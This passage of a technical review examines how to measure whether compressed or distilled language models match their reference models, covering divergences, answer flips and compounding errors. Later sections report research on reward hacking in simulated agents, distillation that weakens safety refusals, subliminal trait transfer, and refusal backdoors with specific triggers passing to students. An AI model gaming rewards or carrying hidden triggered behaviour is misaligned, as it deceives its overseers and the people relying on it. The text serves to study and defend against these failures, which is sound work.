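The largest log-ratio involves no averaging. Here it is the logarithm of 10,000, because over a million conversations the candidate would give about 10,000 harmful replies and the reference model about one. That difference matters to a safety team, but the measure can also be large when the difference doesn't matter. An answer whose probability rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ has a log-ratio of 23, although nobody will ever see it. A team that can define "harmful" may do better to estimate the probability of a harmful reply directly.

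### Equal scores and changed answers

Accuracy is coarser than any of these measures because it only sorts answers into right and wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that a test that compares only whether replies pass an automatic check can find no difference between models whose replies differ. In the total score, questions that only one model gets right also offset questions that only the other gets right.

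In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta and colleagues call a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, a "flip". They compared six ways of compressing a model on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count as flips, and including them would raise the totals on multiple-choice tests by another 20–40%.

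The gains and losses nearly cancel because compression changes wrong answers more often than right ones. This offsets the fact that, on a question with four options, only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right, while any change to a right answer makes it wrong. Wrong answers change more often because they tend to have a smaller margin, which is the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Compression shifts all the probabilities a little, and this overturns narrow margins more often than wide ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

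Suppose such a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It loses 30 of them. About 53 of its 400 wrong answers change, and if half of those become right, it gains about 26. The score falls by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers have flipped between right and wrong.

Flips may not matter to someone whose task closely resembles the exam. But when GPT-4 graded performance on a set of two-turn conversations, models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals, even though their exam scores had hardly changed.

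Measures can also rank distilled models differently. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, scored student models on accuracy, top-1 agreement with the teacher, and how much the wording of their reasoning overlapped with the teacher's. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, students that agreed more with their teacher tended to be less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.63). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy and overlap in reasoning were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

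A count of flips needs a baseline too, because some answers change when the same model runs on different software, restarts, or processes its questions in different batches. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports only the flips beyond this baseline. If restarting a model changes 1% of its answers and compressing it changes 3%, compression accounts for about two of the three percentage points.

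### Converting a divergence into changed decisions

Published reports on compressed models usually give an average KL divergence, but a reader may want to know how many flips that represents. A flip is any token at which the two models' most likely choices differ, whether or not either is correct. Felicio measured how KL divergence relates to flips on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models.

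The share of flipped tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a range of 0.89 to 1.29 in 95% of cases. For the same KL divergence, however, the number of flips could vary fourfold between models and texts.

A small disturbance to a model changes its margins in proportion to the disturbance's size, but changes KL in proportion to the square of that size. Flips therefore follow the square root of KL at each token. Reports average KL over all tokens first, so two models with the same reported KL can flip different shares of tokens. Suppose one compressed model has a KL of 0.01 at every token, and another has 0.25 at 4% of tokens and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.01, but the average square root of KL is 0.1 for the first and 0.02 for the second. In Felicio's data, the share of flipped tokens was roughly half the average square root, so the first model would flip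 about 5% of tokens and the second about 1%.

On school mathematics problems, a few uncertain tokens account for most of the divergence, while in ordinary prose it is spread more evenly across tokens. When Felicio compared pairs of altered models across different models and texts, the one with more flips scored better on KL in 11% of cases and on total variation in 1%. When both models were altered from the same original and tested on the same text, this happened with KL only 0.2% of the time. A developer can therefore use KL to choose between two compressed versions of one model, but should be wary of comparing KL figures from two reports.

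The harmful reply at the start of this section is an exception to the rule that flips match total variation, since its total variation is 0.01 and it produces no flips. Felicio also proved that the most likely token at a position can change only if the total variation there is at least half the original margin. The reference model's margin on that question is almost 1, so a total variation below about 0.5 can't produce a flip. Flips nearly match total variation under compression because compression disturbs all the probabilities in a fairly random way. Fine-tuning is more selective, and Felicio warns against assuming the rule holds there without checking.

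The flip rate also doesn't measure damage. On one small Gemma model, two ways of removing weights produced the same KL and nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Whose text supplies the inputs

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When comparing whole replies, the choice of divergence therefore also determines which inputs the models are compared on.

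Let h_n be the prefix at step n, meaning the prompt together with the first n − 1 tokens of the reply. The probability that P writes a whole reply y of H tokens is a product:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|h₁) · P(y₂|h₂) · … · P(y_H|h_H)

The same holds for Q. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

log( P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ) = Σ_n log( P(y_n|h_n) / Q(y_n|h_n) )

KL(P‖Q) is the average of the left-hand side over replies that P writes. To average one term on the right, first hold the prefix fixed and average over P's choice of the next token. This gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Then average over the prefixes, which P also wrote:

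KL(P‖Q) = Σ_n E_{h_n∼P} [ KL( P(·|h_n) ‖ Q(·|h_n) ) ]

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) prove it for both directions in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. If P and Q are swapped, the prefixes come from Q, so the direction of KL determines which model's text supplies the inputs.

Suppose the reference model P opens a reply with a false statement with probability 0.001, and the candidate Q does so with probability 0.1. The two models behave identically after a true opening, but after a false one, P corrects itself with probability 0.99 and Q with probability 0.01, a difference of about 4.5 nats.

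| Source of the difference | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of opening | 0.100 | 0.367 |
| What follows a false opening | 0.0045 | 0.450 |
| Total | 0.104 | 0.817 |

The candidate's failure to correct itself counts a hundred times as much in the second column, because the candidate gets into that situation a hundred times as often.

An evaluator who can see both models' full probabilities may also compute KL(P‖Q) for each next token on text that Q wrote. This measure is valid, but it equals neither of the KL divergences between whole replies. Averaging over the tokens in each reply, as many studies do, also breaks the exact identity between per-token and whole-reply KL when replies vary in length. A reported KL is hard to interpret unless the report states the direction and who wrote the text.

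### Small errors in long tasks

People who train robots and game players by imitation met this problem earlier. A learner that copies an expert from recordings can have a low error rate on those recordings and still do badly alone, because its first mistake may put it in a situation the expert never got into. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the resulting harm can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step in the expert's situations, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

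*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short explanation. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it is lost from then on, the remaining T − t + 1 steps all go wrong. Adding these up for ε = 0.001 gives the following:

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps predicted from the expert's situations (Tε) | Wrong steps when the learner acts alone | Error rate in the learner's own situations |
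|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 37% |

An evaluator who used the recordings would report an error rate of 0.1% in both rows. An on-policy test, in which the learner acts and the evaluator asks what the expert would have done, would give the rates in the last column.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proved that when ε is the on-policy error rate, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a driver drifts slightly out of lane, u is small because the expert can steer back, but if the driver goes off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the on-policy bound is then no better than the other bound. The on-policy error rate is easier to obtain for language models than for robots,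 because a reference model with open weights can assign probabilities to any text, including the candidate's mistakes, while a human driver would have to judge each new situation.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that part of the T² problem comes from measuring errors one step at a time. They instead use the probability that the learner and expert choose different actions at least once in a run. In the 100-step example this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because they face the same situations until their first disagreement. If the loss over a run is at most R, the learner's expected extra loss is at most R times this probability. In the example, that limit is 9.5 wrong steps, and the actual figure is 4.9. Someone with only recordings of the expert can therefore get a valid limit by counting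 the runs in which the learner disagrees with the expert at least once. This works best when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Two copies of a chatbot that samples at random will nearly always disagree somewhere in a long reply, so chatbots have to be compared by the probabilities of whole replies.

Foster and colleagues also prove that a learner trained on whole runs with the usual logarithmic loss can avoid errors that grow with length. The proof assumes that the learner can copy the expert exactly, but a small student often can't copy a large teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then grow with length again. In the worst case, any training method that adds up next-token losses, on-policy or not, produces a student whose squared distance from the teacher exceeds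 the best achievable by a factor proportional to the reply's length.

### Distillation on the student's own text

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The student writes a reply, the teacher gives probabilities for the next token at each point in that reply, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives compounding errors as a reason for training on the student's own replies. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) writes the usual objective as the sum of KL(student‖teacher) over the student's own prefixes. By the chain rule, the expected value of this sum is KL(student‖teacher) over whole replies, which weights each reply by the student's probability of writing it.

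The training loss therefore also measures fidelity, on a reference distribution that changes as the student learns. As *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, this direction of KL, KL(student‖teacher), heavily penalises replies that are unlikely under the teacher, but puts little direct pressure on the student to learn teacher behaviour that the student never produces. Suppose the teacher has three ways of solving a problem and uses each a third of the time, while the student has mastered the first and always uses it. KL(student‖teacher) is then fairly low, at ln 3 or about 1.1 nats, while KL(teacher‖student) is infinite.

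The measure an evaluator would choose for a deployed student, including the text it uses, may not be the best one for training that student. Piskorz and colleagues varied the direction of KL and the source of the text separately, using Llama teachers with eight billion parameters and students with one billion. Averaged over medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, the best accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Training with KL(teacher‖student) gave 71–73% in every setting they tried, while results with KL(student‖teacher) ranged from 35% to 72%. The student's own text did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show which students copied their teachers most closely.

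### Comparing agents by the situations they reach

Developers also use divergences to restrain an agent while they train it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score on an imperfect measure of success while doing badly at the real task. A common safeguard is to penalise the agent for departing from a trusted base policy, a rule for choosing actions that is already considered acceptable. The base policy serves as the reference model, and the penalty is a divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this penalty should depend on the situations the agent reaches, not just on the probabilities of its actions at each step.

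One of their examples is a controller that gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The imperfect reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the trained controller tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. At any one moment the two controllers' action probabilities are close, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore base the penalty on occupancy measures. An agent's occupancy measure gives the share of its time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps usually counting for less:

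μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ_t γᵗ · 1{ s_t = s and a_t = a } ]

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the agent takes action a in situation s at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's average reward is the sum, over all s and a, of μ(s, a) times the reward for taking a in s, so two agents with the same occupancy measure earn the same average reward under any reward that depends only on s and a. Similar action probabilities give no comparable assurance, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

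They trained agents in four simulated environments with each kind of penalty, tuned its strength, and measured the true reward (higher is better):

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
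| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the worst reward hacking, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks only the penalty on occupancy let the agent improve on the base policy. A version that compared only situations, not actions, did worse in traffic control (−2.18), so leaving out actions can be a mistake.

The chain rule helps to explain the insulin result. If two controllers differ by an average of only 0.001 nats per step, the sum over 10,000 steps is 10 nats, which is enough for almost completely different outcomes. The penalty on action probabilities was already on-policy, meaning it was measured in the agent's own situations, but that isn't sufficient if the evaluator looks only at the average per step.

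For a chatbot that answers a single message, the two comparisons are the same, because the user supplies the situation and the whole reply is one action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools. Their experiments tested penalties during training, so they provide only indirect evidence about how to compare two finished agents. Comparing occupancy is also harder, because nobody can calculate the divergence exactly in a complicated environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it by training a separate network to tell the two agents' situations apart.

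The penalties in the table use the chi-squared divergence, which is Σ Q²/P − 1 for a candidate Q and a reference P. It grows much faster than KL when the candidate does something the reference almost never does. For the harmful reply whose probability rose from 0.000001 to 0.01, it is about 100, compared with 0.082 for KL(candidate‖reference). In most of the experiments, chi-squared did at least as well as KL.

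### From many inputs to one verdict

Each of these measures gives one number per input, and the evaluator still has to combine those numbers. Suppose candidate A differs from the reference model by 0.01 in total variation on each of 10,000 prompts, while candidate B differs by 1 on 100 of those prompts and matches exactly on the rest.

| Summary over the prompts | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
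| Average | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 95th percentile | 0.01 | 0 |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.01 | 1 |

The 95th percentile makes B look like the better copy because it doesn't depend on how large the differences are on the prompts above it. The average of the worst 1% does reflect the size of the largest differences, and it is steadier than the maximum because it uses more than one prompt. The worst-input view requires the maximum, but a maximum over a sample covers only the prompts in that sample.

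An evaluator who can say how much harm each kind of change does can use the average harm as the measure, and hardly needs a general divergence. If a clumsy sentence in a hospital's letters does no harm and a wrong dose does a great deal, the hospital should count wrong doses. When the harms are less clear, it can check several divergences against doctors' judgments. It could score several compressed versions of its model with each divergence on last month's letters, have doctors count the mistakes that matter, and keep the divergence that ranks the versions in the same order as the doctors do.

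Felicio ran a test of this kind for speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one propose tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. When the models sample at random, the chance of acceptance at each token is exactly 1 minus the total variation. That formula doesn't hold when the large model always picks its most likely token, so Felicio compared predictions with the acceptance rates of a working system. Predictions from total variation were off by 1.1–2.4% on average. Those from KL were off by 2.5–5.1% on mathematics and 18–22% on programming, so total variation is the better choice for predicting acceptance rates.

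Such a test needs outcomes that happen often enough to be counted. If the reference model gives a harmful reply once in a million tries, a hospital that handles a few thousand letters a month will probably never see one. So the hospital has to choose its measure by deciding which mistakes it could not accept.

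## Whether a student that matches its teacher on some inputs matches it on others

In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's answers to one set of inputs, and people then use it on others. There are proven limits on how much two models can disagree on new inputs, but they hold only if the old inputs covered the new ones. Researchers have found students that match the teacher on the old inputs but not on new ones, and students that pick up a teacher's trait from inputs unrelated to that trait.

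### What theory guarantees

Suppose an evaluator has measured D on π, and the models now receive inputs from a new distribution π′. If no input is more than M times as likely under π′ as under π, then

D′ = Σ_x π′(x) · d(x) ≤ M · Σ_x π(x) · d(x) = M · D

where d(x) is the divergence on input x. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) states the condition formally, as a bounded likelihood ratio. If D is 0.002 and M is 5, D′ is at most 0.01. If D is zero, D′ is zero too, however large M is.

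The two models in the earlier example differ by 0.9 on a rare language and by 0.001 on everything else. If that language's share of prompts rises from 0.1% to 5%, and the mix of prompts within each language stays the same, M is 50. D was 0.0019, so D′ can't exceed 50 × 0.0019 = 0.095, and it is actually 0.046.

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* also describes a weaker condition, which restricts only the average square of the ratio ρ(x) = π′(x)/π(x). A few inputs may then become much more common. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into another limit:

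D′ ≤ √( E_π[ρ²] · E_π[d²] )

In the same example it gives 0.053, which is close to the true value. But if π contained no prompts in the rare language, neither limit would apply, and the models could differ on that language by any amount.

Long prompts also make M very large. If each of a prompt's 100 tokens is 10% more likely under π′, given the tokens before it, the whole prompt is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. A limit of 13,800 × D is rarely useful, since total variation can't exceed 1.

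Simple models allow a different kind of guarantee. Suppose two models receive whole numbers from 1 to 100, and each answers "high" to numbers above its own cutoff. An evaluator tests them only on the even numbers and finds that they disagree on 2 of the 50. The models disagree only on the numbers between their cutoffs, and a run of consecutive numbers with two even numbers has at most three odd ones. So they disagree on at most 3 of the 50 untested odd numbers.

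The general rule, for any class H of models, is

disagreement on π′ ≤ disagreement on π + Δ_H

where Δ_H is the largest amount by which the disagreement between any two models in H can change from one distribution to the other. In the cutoff example it is 1/50. A well-known bound in research on domain adaptation, which tries to make models trained on one kind of data work on another, rests on this idea.

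The rule is of little use for large neural networks. They can memorise arbitrary answers, so the class contains pairs that agree on every input in one collection and disagree on every input in another. Δ_H is then 1, and the bound places no limit on disagreement in the second collection. However, the bound covers every network that could exist, and for networks produced by ordinary training, the rate of disagreement may change much less between collections.

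### Agreement that follows a line

There is good evidence that pairs of models that agree more on familiar data often agree more on unfamiliar data too. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of neural networks agree on familiar data and on data from a shifted distribution. When the two rates are plotted against each other, with one point for each pair, the points tend to fall on a straight line once the axes are suitably scaled.

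Agreement can still drop on unfamiliar images, but the line lets an evaluator predict the drop from other networks' results. For example, pairs that agree on 80% of familiar images might agree on 60% of unfamiliar ones, and pairs that agree on 90% might agree on 75%. If the evaluator required 85% agreement, the pairs at 90% would pass on the familiar images but fail on the unfamiliar ones.

Accuracy often follows nearly the same line as agreement, so a classifier's accuracy on new data can be estimated without knowing the right answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports this pattern across many networks and datasets but does not claim it is universal. Because the pattern concerns overall agreement, it is little help in detecting a difference confined to a few inputs, and no help in detecting one hidden on purpose.

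### Students that miss on their own training inputs

Agreement can carry over to other inputs only if the student matches its teacher in the first place. Stanton and colleagues found that a small network trained to copy another of the same design on handwritten digits agreed with it on over 99% of digits it hadn't seen. For larger networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement on new photographs stayed below 80%, even after 50,000 synthetic images were added to the distillation data.

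Adding images raised agreement on new photographs but lowered it on the images used for distillation, to 95% with the 50,000 synthetic ones. More inputs give the student more information about what the teacher does, but they also make its task harder. In one test, a student trained on rotated, flipped and recoloured images agreed with its identical teacher on 60% of them. Yet this kind of training gave better agreement on new photographs than some others in which the student matched the teacher more closely on its training images. Ranking students by agreement on their own training inputs could therefore give the wrong order for new photographs. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because some students had harder images.

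Longer training helped only a little. A smaller network reached 79% agreement on its training images after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. Starting the student close to the teacher's final weights did help. Stanton and colleagues mixed those weights with random ones and used the mixture as the student's starting point. With 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, the student still disagreed with the teacher a lot, but at 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Giving the student the weights that the teacher had started from made no difference. Agreement on new photographs was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start.

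Two studies from 2025 followed this up, with mixed results. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only part of the data their teachers had seen. Agreement never reached 100%, but the students that gained most from distillation, compared with ordinary training on the same data, were those whose agreement with the teacher had risen most. Ramesh and colleagues found no reliable link between a student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher on four of their six mathematics tests. Language models may behave differently from image classifiers, which Lanzillotta and colleagues mostly used to study agreement. When they looked inside language models, they found that distilled students often resembled the teacher less than students trained without one.

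### Simplified models that part from the original

A student can also match its teacher almost perfectly on familiar inputs and fail to match it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using simplified copies of the kind researchers make to understand a network. Each copy kept the original's weights but simplified its attention, the part that selects which earlier symbols matter for the next prediction.

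In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To make a simplified copy, they ran the original on 1,000 training sequences, found the few directions in which attention's internal numbers varied most, and discarded the rest. With only four directions left, the copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy often gave different answers.

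Another simplification made the network attend to a single earlier symbol at a time. This copy matched the original on unfamiliar patterns. It differed only on another kind of unfamiliar input, brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original.

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers on functions written in Java. Simplified copies matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was widest where a network had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. When they simplified one component, the copy and the original agreed on 75% of these predictions in Java and on as few as 61% in one of the other languages.

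A likely reason is that the simplification kept whatever mattered most on the sample. It removes features that barely vary there, which has little effect on the sample even if the network needs those features on other inputs. These copies shared nearly all their weights with the original, so even models with a common origin may not match on other inputs.

### Harmless questions and harmful requests

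Refusals are a practical case, because people usually distil models on ordinary questions. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a student on 25,000 answers that a medical model gave to harmless questions. They then tried 50 harmful prompts on three models and had a safety classifier judge the replies. They also tried 5,000 prompts that another model made by rewording seed prompts.

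| Model | Unsafe replies, 50 prompts | Unsafe replies, 5,000 reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 86% | 65% |
| Teacher | 66% | 49% |
| Student's starting model, untuned | 46% | 48% |

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between student and teacher, even with only fifty prompts. The classifier rated the two models differently on ten prompts, and the totals imply that the student was the unsafe one every time. If the two models were equally likely to be the unsafe one, that would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

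The study is weaker evidence that a good match failed to carry over, because the match on harmless questions was poor. On a standard score for similarity of meaning to the teacher's replies, the student's replies scored 0.42 and the untuned model's scored 0.50. On another score, the student did slightly better than the untuned model, with 0.35 against 0.32. Jahan and Sun nevertheless describe the student's fidelity as strong. The safety verdicts are also odd. The teacher gave a real answer to only 14% of the 50 prompts, so at least 26 of its replies must have counted as both refusals and unsafe.

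Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured how distillation on harmless instructions changed a student's own refusals. A small Gemma model complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before distillation, 51.4% after distillation in the chat format that people normally use, and 19.2% after distillation on the same instructions in plain text. All the tests used the chat format, so the students trained in that format changed most.

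This comparison is between the student and an earlier version of the same model, so it doesn't show how far either was from the teacher. The change in compliance also may not come from copying a teacher, since fine-tuning the same model on the dataset's own answers, in the chat format and with no teacher, raised compliance to 53.2%. Harmless questions rarely call for a refusal, so training on them does little to preserve refusals, whether or not a teacher supplies the answers.

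### Traits that travel through unrelated inputs

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered a kind of transfer they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of these lists. The student never sees the instruction or the word "cat". Sometimes the fine-tuned student nevertheless says "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

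Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation that requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), under suitable conditions, training such a student on its teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

A short calculation shows why. Let Δ be a small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J record how strongly each weight affects the outputs on the student's training inputs. On those inputs the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this change by the teacher's change, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives

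(student's change) · (teacher's change) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The sum can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. The sum is zero only if the teacher's new trait left its outputs on those inputs unchanged.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows what happens when a student and its teacher start from different weights. The model's output on number tasks is a + b, and its preference for cats is a. The teacher starts with both weights at zero, and training it to prefer cats raises a to 1. This also raises its number output to 1, and three students then train until their number outputs are 1 too.

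| Student's starting weights (a, b) | Number output before training | Weights after training | Fondness for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), as the teacher's were | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | (−0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 |

All three students match the teacher perfectly on numbers. The student that shared the teacher's initialization acquires half of the teacher's preference for cats, another acquires none, and the third develops a preference against them. An evaluator who checks only the training inputs can't tell which of these has happened.

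The theorem applies to small steps, and it gives the direction in which the student moves but not how far. It also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, while the teacher in the experiment by Nief and colleagues only had an extra instruction. Finding out how strong the effect is in real language models requires experiments.

### How robust subliminal learning is

Nief and colleagues think the effect is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. In their tests, the effect was weak at low ranks, grew as the rank increased, and then faded at high ranks. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it didn't appear at any rank for dolphins. When they trained all the weights instead,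 the effect disappeared.

A student's stated favourite animal also depended on wording unrelated to animals. One student had trained on numbers under the standard opening instruction of Qwen, a Chinese model family. At rank 32, it named "wolf" as its favourite animal in 50.4% of replies with that instruction and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. An auditor who left out the instruction would have missed most of the change.

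The claim that LoRA is responsible now looks too strong. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a model with 160 million parameters when they trained all its weights with plain gradient descent. The effect may still depend on LoRA in the larger chat models Nief and colleagues studied, which had four and seven billion parameters.

There is a similar dispute over whether the teacher and student must share starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network for producing data, and concludes that they must. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers trained several versions with different starting weights and different orderings of the training text. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

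| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Teacher and student don't strictly need a shared start, but without one the effect is usually tiny. The medians overstate even this small effect because they leave out the runs that failed to beat the controls. There were exceptions, including one run in the bottom row that gained 61.1 points. In OLMo, another model family, starting weights mattered less. The median gain was 2.1 points when teacher and student shared only starting weights, 3.4 when they shared only the training text, and 9.6 when they were the same model.

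Stanton and colleagues found no benefit from shared starting weights, which seems to conflict with the Pythia results. The two may differ because of how far the student starts from the trained teacher. Stanton's teachers began with random weights and trained for a long time, so they probably ended up far from where they started. In subliminal learning experiments, the teacher is a finished language model with a little fine-tuning, or just a new instruction, so the student starts close to it. This explanation fits the sudden jump in agreement when Stanton and colleagues started students near the teacher's final weights.

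Some of the signal is in how often individual numbers appear. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began its lists with each number, then made new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. In Pythia models, the artificial lists kept 40–92% of the transfer. In OLMo models, they kept only 5–36%, so most of the transfer there must come from something else, such as the order of the numbers.

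Preferences also transfer in on-policy distillation on ordinary text. A few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students trained on number lists often become more inclined towards related traits as well as the teacher's own. An evaluator who tests only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss other changes in the student.

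### Why triggered behaviour usually stays behind

A preference for cats is a broad trait because it can slightly change what a model does on many inputs, while a backdoor depends on its trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared another broad trait, knowledge that a teacher had gained by training on benchmark questions, with a refusal backdoor.

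Some of that knowledge passed to the student through lists of numbers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a small student's score rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after it trained on numbers from a teacher with benchmark training. Numbers from a teacher without that training lowered the score from 50.0% to 47.4%. The effect was much weaker on GPQA, a harder science test. The student's score rose from 26.3% to 29.8% with numbers from the benchmark-trained teacher and to 28.3% with numbers from the other, a difference of three questions out of 198.

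The backdoored teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger. The triggers were a set of common words ("name", "difference" and "many") and the number 86465. Students trained either on text their teacher had written or on its full probabilities for each next token. The table shows how often a Gemma student refused when the trigger was present.

| Training signal | Common words | 86465 |
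|---|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Number lists written by the teacher | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary replies written by the teacher | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Teacher's probabilities, number prompts | 2.0% | 35.0% |
| Teacher's probabilities, ordinary prompts | 85.5% | 44.0% |

In the two-weight model, a backdoor would be a third weight, c, that affects the output only when the trigger is present. Number outputs don't depend on c, so training on them would not change it. Real networks don't separate their functions so neatly, and a backdoor can slightly change the output probabilities even without the trigger. Suppose it raises the chance of a refusal on ordinary prompts from 0.01% to 0.1%. A set of 3,000 written replies would contain about three refusals, too few to learn from, but a student trained on the probabilities would get a small signal of the backdoor from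 every prompt.

The inputs matter as well. The common-word trigger transferred only on ordinary prompts, where those words occur, while the numeric one also transferred on number prompts. The presence of a trigger's words or numbers in the prompts can't fully explain this, since the numeric trigger did slightly better on ordinary prompts than on number prompts. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of these conditions only once, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between 2.0% and 85.5% is hard to attribute to luck.

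The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, and the students almost always paraphrased it. A check for the exact sentence gave a refusal rate of zero for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time.

### What decides, and how to test it

Whether a match carries over to other inputs probably depends most on whether the training inputs regularly elicit the behaviour in question. If they do, the student is trained directly on what the teacher does, and a close match on those inputs is informative. If they don't, the starting weights matter more. A student whose starting weights are close to its teacher's tends to pick up the teacher's other traits, which can include unwanted ones, while a student with different starting weights is more likely to keep its old behaviour or drift. The more a behaviour depends on a particular trigger, the less either training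 coverage or similar starting weights helps, because inputs without the trigger barely constrain what a model does when the trigger appears.

A company that distils a model on ordinary questions should therefore not expect the student to learn the teacher's refusals or rare safeguards, even if it started from the same weights as the teacher. The company should include harmful requests in the distillation data and test the student on different ones. Clean-looking data is also poor evidence that a student hasn't inherited its teacher's bias.

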